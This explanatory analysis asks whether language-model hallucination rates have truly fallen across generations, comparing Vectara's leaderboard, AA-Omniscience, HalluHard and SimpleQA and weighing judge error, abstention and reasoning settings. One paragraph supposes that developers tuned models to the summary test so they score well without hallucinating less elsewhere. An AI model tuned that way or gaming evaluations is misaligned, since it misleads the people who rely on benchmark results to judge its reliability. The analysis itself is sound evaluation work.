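Google's and Anthropic's hallucination rates fell by more than 11 points between 2023 and 2025, far more than sampling noise could explain. Nearly all of Anthropic's fall had happened by 2024. The changes at OpenAI and Meta are within the margin of error. xAI's rate fell and then rose, and both changes are larger than sampling noise.

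Mixing the two judges' scores would make progress since GPT-4 look about twice as large as it was, and Anthropic's progress about a third as large. An early copy of Vectara's documentation gives Claude 2 a rate of 8.5% under HHEM-1.0, about half its rate under HHEM-2.1, probably for the same summaries. Comparing that 8.5% with Claude Opus 4.1's rate under HHEM-2.1 gives a fall of 4.3 points, but the fall is 13.2 points when both models are scored with HHEM-2.1.

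Intel, whose Neural-Chat-7B did well on the early leaderboard, published a testimonial that described "steady improvement" in factual consistency as an industry trend. The later table shows large improvements at two companies, but not steady improvement across the industry. In that table, Neural-Chat-7B, a small model from 2023, has a hallucination rate of 2.6%, while OpenAI's o3, from 2025, has a rate of 6.8%.

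For Google and Anthropic, the remaining doubt is whether HHEM errs equally often on old and new summaries. Length doesn't explain the fall in Anthropic's hallucination rate, because Claude Opus 4.1 wrote longer summaries than Claude 2 (107 words against 88) and so had more chances to hallucinate. HHEM's errors could explain the whole fall only if it caught hallucinations about a quarter as often in Opus 4.1's summaries as in Claude 2's, wrongly flagged about 13 percentage points more of Claude 2's summaries, or did some of both. Some improvement therefore seems likely, but its size is unknown without human labels for both models' summaries.

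Developers may also have tuned their models to this kind of test. Most of the articles came from a public collection of news stories, and Vectara had published the models' summaries and a free version of its judge. There is no direct evidence that any company tuned its models this way, but a model tuned to write short, safe news summaries would score well on this test without necessarily hallucinating less on other tasks.

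### GPT-5.6 Terra and GPT-6.1 Terra

The fall for OpenAI's lower-cost Terra models is much larger. On AA-Omniscience v1.1, the reported hallucination rate is 89.4% for GPT-5.6 Terra and 34.5% for GPT-6.1 Terra, while reported accuracy rises from 42.3% to 47.6%. Converted to shares of all questions, these rates are

GPT-5.6 Terra: (100% − 42.3%) × 0.894 = 51.6% wrong,

GPT-6.1 Terra: (100% − 47.6%) × 0.345 = 18.1% wrong.

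Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking* states that each model answers the 3,000 questions once. If the reported figures are right, the counts are approximately these:

| | GPT-5.6 Terra | GPT-6.1 Terra | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 1,269 | 1,428 | +159 |
| Wrong | 1,547 | 542 | −1,005 |
| Partially correct or abstained | 184 | 1,030 | +846 |

GPT-6.1 Terra's share of wrong answers was 33.5 points lower than its predecessor's, with a margin of error of about 2.3 points. The drop came mainly from less guessing, since most of the wrong answers were replaced by abstentions or partial answers. Only about a sixth of the net change was a gain in correct answers.

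For judge error alone to explain this fall, both models would have to be wrong equally often. If the judge marked all of GPT-5.6 Terra's wrong answers as wrong, it would then have done so for only 35% of GPT-6.1 Terra's and given the other 1,005 a different grade. If it graded all of those 1,005 answers as correct, GPT-6.1 Terra's true accuracy would be only 14%, a third of its predecessor's. If it graded them as partial answers or abstentions, about 98% of the answers with those grades would really be wrong.

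Errors in the other direction are no more plausible. If the judge had marked 1,005 of GPT-5.6 Terra's correct answers as wrong, the model's true accuracy would be 76%. That is higher than the 68% Artificial Analysis lists for Claude Fable 5.1, the most accurate model when version 1.1 was introduced.

The benchmark's published grading prompt treats some hedged guesses as abstentions, which could cause a smaller distortion. If a quarter of GPT-6.1 Terra's 1,030 partial answers and abstentions were really wrong guesses with a disclaimer, its share of wrong answers would be 27% instead of 18%, still about half of its predecessor's. Someone could easily check this by reading a random 100 of those answers. If none were wrong guesses, the share of wrong guesses among all 1,030 would probably be below 3%.

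Family preference probably doesn't explain the fall either. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), the benchmark's judge, GPT-5.6 Luna, belongs to the same model family as GPT-5.6 Terra. Any leniency towards its own family should therefore have helped Terra, the older model.

OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.1 Terra* also describes the model as a significant improvement in factuality. Blake (2026) reports in *Enterprise AI Hallucinations Now Have Layered Controls* that the error rate on OpenAI's internal benchmarks fell from 53.6% to 16.7%, close to the fall calculated above. This is some supporting evidence, but OpenAI built the model and chose the test.

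The fall on AA-Omniscience therefore almost certainly reflects a real drop in how often the model gives wrong answers to this kind of question. GPT-6.1 Terra may not be as cautious elsewhere, because the benchmark's prompt tells models that admitting ignorance is better than answering wrongly, and most users don't include that instruction.

The evidence for another pair of OpenAI models is less decisive. Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6.1 Sol replaces GPT-6 Sol* (2026) reports that the hallucination rate fell from 60% to 54% while accuracy rose by 8 points. If GPT-6 Sol's accuracy was between 40% and 60%, the share of wrong answers fell by 7 to 8 points, more than sampling noise. But a judge that missed 22% to 28% of the newer model's wrong answers, and none of the older one's, could produce the same result. So large a shift in the judge's miss rate is unlikely, because the judge has a reference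 answer to check against and the models were released a week apart, but it is much more plausible than the shift needed for Terra.

Accuracy alone can't establish a trend in hallucination, because a model can rank highly while guessing at every question it doesn't know. In November 2026, Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) placed GPT-6.2 Astra second to Claude Fable 5.2 for accuracy on AA-Omniscience v1.1, but that ranking doesn't show how often either model guessed.

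### HalluHard: checking the sources a model cites

If a newer model also does better on a test with a different task and a different judge, one judge's quirks are less likely to explain the improvement. *HalluHard* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, 2026) provides such a test, with 950 opening questions about law, research papers, medical guidelines and programming. The candidate model answers an opening question and then two follow-ups, which another language model writes based on the conversation so far. Every question includes an instruction to cite sources for factual claims.

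Outside programming, the judge checks up to five randomly chosen claims from each answer. For each one, it

1. searches the web for evidence, up to five times, stopping when it has enough;
2. opens promising web pages and PDFs, and keeps the most relevant passages;
3. decides whether the cited source exists, and whether it supports the claim.

The claim counts as hallucinated if it fails on either point. In one example, a model correctly cites the paper on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, but describes the questions as covering "time-sensitive knowledge". SimpleQA's questions had to have answers that don't change over time. SAFE, the earlier judge that also uses Google searches, reads only the short excerpts in the search results, so it could miss such an error.

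Programming answers rarely cite sources. There, the judge reads the whole answer and looks for packages, functions and installation commands that don't exist.

To validate the judge, two postgraduate students checked more than 120 claims from ten answers about research papers, which took them around ten hours. The table shows how often each automated judge agreed with the labels the students settled on.

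| | Whether the source exists | Whether it supports the claim |
|---|---|---|
| The two students with each other | 93.5% | 92.5% |
| HalluHard's judge | 97.0% | 87.9% |
| OpenAI's model with web search | 98.0% | 84.9% |
| SAFE | 94.0% | 81.8% |

This sample is too small to rank the judges. HalluHard's lead over OpenAI's model on the second question amounts to about four claims. The 87.9% is also less impressive because most claims about research papers failed the test. Without web search, the source didn't support 73.8% of the claims by GPT-5.2 with reasoning and 83.9% of those by Claude Opus 4.5. If the ten answers were similar, a judge that rejected every claim would have agreed with the students roughly 74% to 84% of the time.

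The benchmark shows a clear difference between two OpenAI models. Without reasoning or web search, the average hallucination rate was 71.8% for GPT-5 and 58.8% for GPT-5.2, and GPT-5.2 had the lower rate in all four subjects. With reasoning, the averages were 64.8% and 53.8%.

Errors in one conversation aren't independent, since Fan and colleagues found that 3% to 20% of the wrong references in a first answer reappeared later. But even if each conversation counts as only one observation, the 13-point fall from GPT-5 to GPT-5.2 without reasoning has a margin of error of about 5.5 points. The fall could still be due to judging if the judge caught all of GPT-5's hallucinations and missed 18% of GPT-5.2's. The human check was too small to rule that out. For the Terra models, the judge would have had to miss 65%. So GPT-5.2 probably did hallucinate less than GPT-5 on this test, but the evidence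 is weaker than for the Terra models.

The reasoning setting can affect the hallucination rate more than the model generation does. On the legal questions, the rate fell from 52.8% for GPT-5 to 46.4% for GPT-5.2, both without reasoning. Setting GPT-5.2's reasoning to high lowered it further, to 25.7%. If a trend compared an old model without reasoning to a new one with it, most of the difference would come from the reasoning setting.

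### Where the tests agree

Only a few successive models have had scores published for several tests under unchanged conditions. The clearest case is OpenAI's move from o3 to GPT-5, where hallucination rates fell in both Vectara's August 2025 table and OpenAI's own check of ChatGPT traffic.

| Newer and older model | One test | Another test | Same direction? |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 and o3 | Vectara, old test: 1.4% and 6.8% | ChatGPT traffic: 4.5% and 12.7% of claims | Yes |
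| GPT-5 and GPT-4o | Vectara, old test: 1.4% or 4.9%, and 1.5% | ChatGPT traffic: 9.6% and 12.9% of claims | Unclear |
| Later GPT-5 models and GPT-5 | HalluHard, GPT-5.2: 58.8% and 71.8% | AA-Omniscience v1, GPT-5.5: 86% and 81% | No |

Two tests would agree on the direction half the time by chance, so the agreement in the first row is modest evidence on its own. It is more convincing because both falls are large, the tasks are different, and GPT-5's summaries on Vectara's test were longer than o3's. But GPT-5 scored 1.4% at its high reasoning setting. At its minimal setting it scored 4.9%, which is within the margin of error of o3's score.

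In the second row, whether the score on Vectara's test rises or falls depends on which GPT-5 setting is used. ChatGPT's faster version of GPT-5 doesn't correspond exactly to either setting, so we can't say that the two tests conflict.

The conflict in the last row comes from the denominator. As a share of all questions, wrong answers fell from about 49% for GPT-5 to 37% for GPT-5.5, so both tests then show an improvement. The comparison is still rough because the two tests used different successors to GPT-5, and Artificial Analysis may have changed its judge between the two results.

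Other well-known tests so far provide little evidence about differences between model generations. Google's FACTS Grounding replaced its judges, which breaks its trend in the same way as Vectara's. *SimpleQA Verified* (Haas, Yona and colleagues, 2025) introduced a 1,000-question version of SimpleQA with duplicates removed, wrong reference answers corrected and topics balanced. Gemini 2.5 Pro had the highest F1 score, 55.6, ahead of GPT-5 and other leading models, but these models are all from the same period. The grading prompt also changed, so comparing a new model's score on SimpleQA Verified with an older model's score on the original SimpleQA would repeat the mistake in the GPT-4 trend.

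### When disagreement is about ability

Tests can also give conflicting results when every judge is right, because the tests require different abilities. The results for Gemini 3 Pro and Claude 4.5 Haiku, both from late 2025, are an example.

| Test | Gemini 3 Pro | Claude 4.5 Haiku |
|---|---|---|
| HalluHard, without web search | 61.9% | 79.5% |
| Vectara, new test | 13.6% | 9.8% |
| AA-Omniscience v1, hallucination rate | 88% | 26% |
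| AA-Omniscience v1, accuracy | 54% | 16% |

Haiku's rate on Vectara's test comes from the third-party compilation, but the other two tests conflict with each other even if that rate is excluded. On AA-Omniscience, Haiku can keep its hallucination rate low by abstaining. HalluHard requires detailed answers with sources, which favours a model that knows more. Fan and colleagues found that models abstain much more often on short factual questions than in long, open-ended answers. A newer model that has learned to say "I don't know" on short questions may therefore show no improvement in long answers. This is a reason not to extend the Terra result to other tasks.

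*Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* (2024), which introduced SimpleQA, leaves open whether better performance on short answers carries over to long ones.

Scores also depend on the kind of question. In a separate experiment, Fan and colleagues asked models about real but obscure artworks and papers, and about invented ones. The models tended to recognise the invented items and abstain, but they often guessed about the obscure ones. A new generation could therefore appear much more cautious on a test of invented items but little changed on a test of obscure facts.

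Web search reversed the ranking of two models on HalluHard, even with the same questions and judge. Without search, GPT-5.2 with reasoning had a hallucination rate of 53.8%, lower than Claude Opus 4.5's 60.0%. With search, Opus had the lower rate, at 30.2% against 38.2%. Fan and colleagues observed that Claude cited more encyclopedia-style sources and GPT more research papers. Many papers were available mainly as PDFs, which the models couldn't open from the search results, so GPT may have described papers it hadn't fully read. Opus's advantage may have come partly from choosing sources that were easier to read.

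Fan and colleagues also question whether tests like Vectara's measure a tendency to hallucinate. A model must follow an instruction to use only the supplied text, so it fails if it adds a true fact from memory. On this view, some of the fall in hallucination scores for Google's and Anthropic's models could come from better instruction-following. That would still help a company that wants summaries of its own documents, but it wouldn't show that the models invent fewer facts.

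An experiment could test whether newer models invent less or are just better at obeying the ban on outside knowledge. Old and new models would summarise the same articles twice, once with the ban and once without it, and people would label any additions as true or false. If the newer models added fewer false statements under both prompts, they would be inventing less. If their only advantage was adding fewer true statements under the ban, the trend would reflect better obedience to the prompt.
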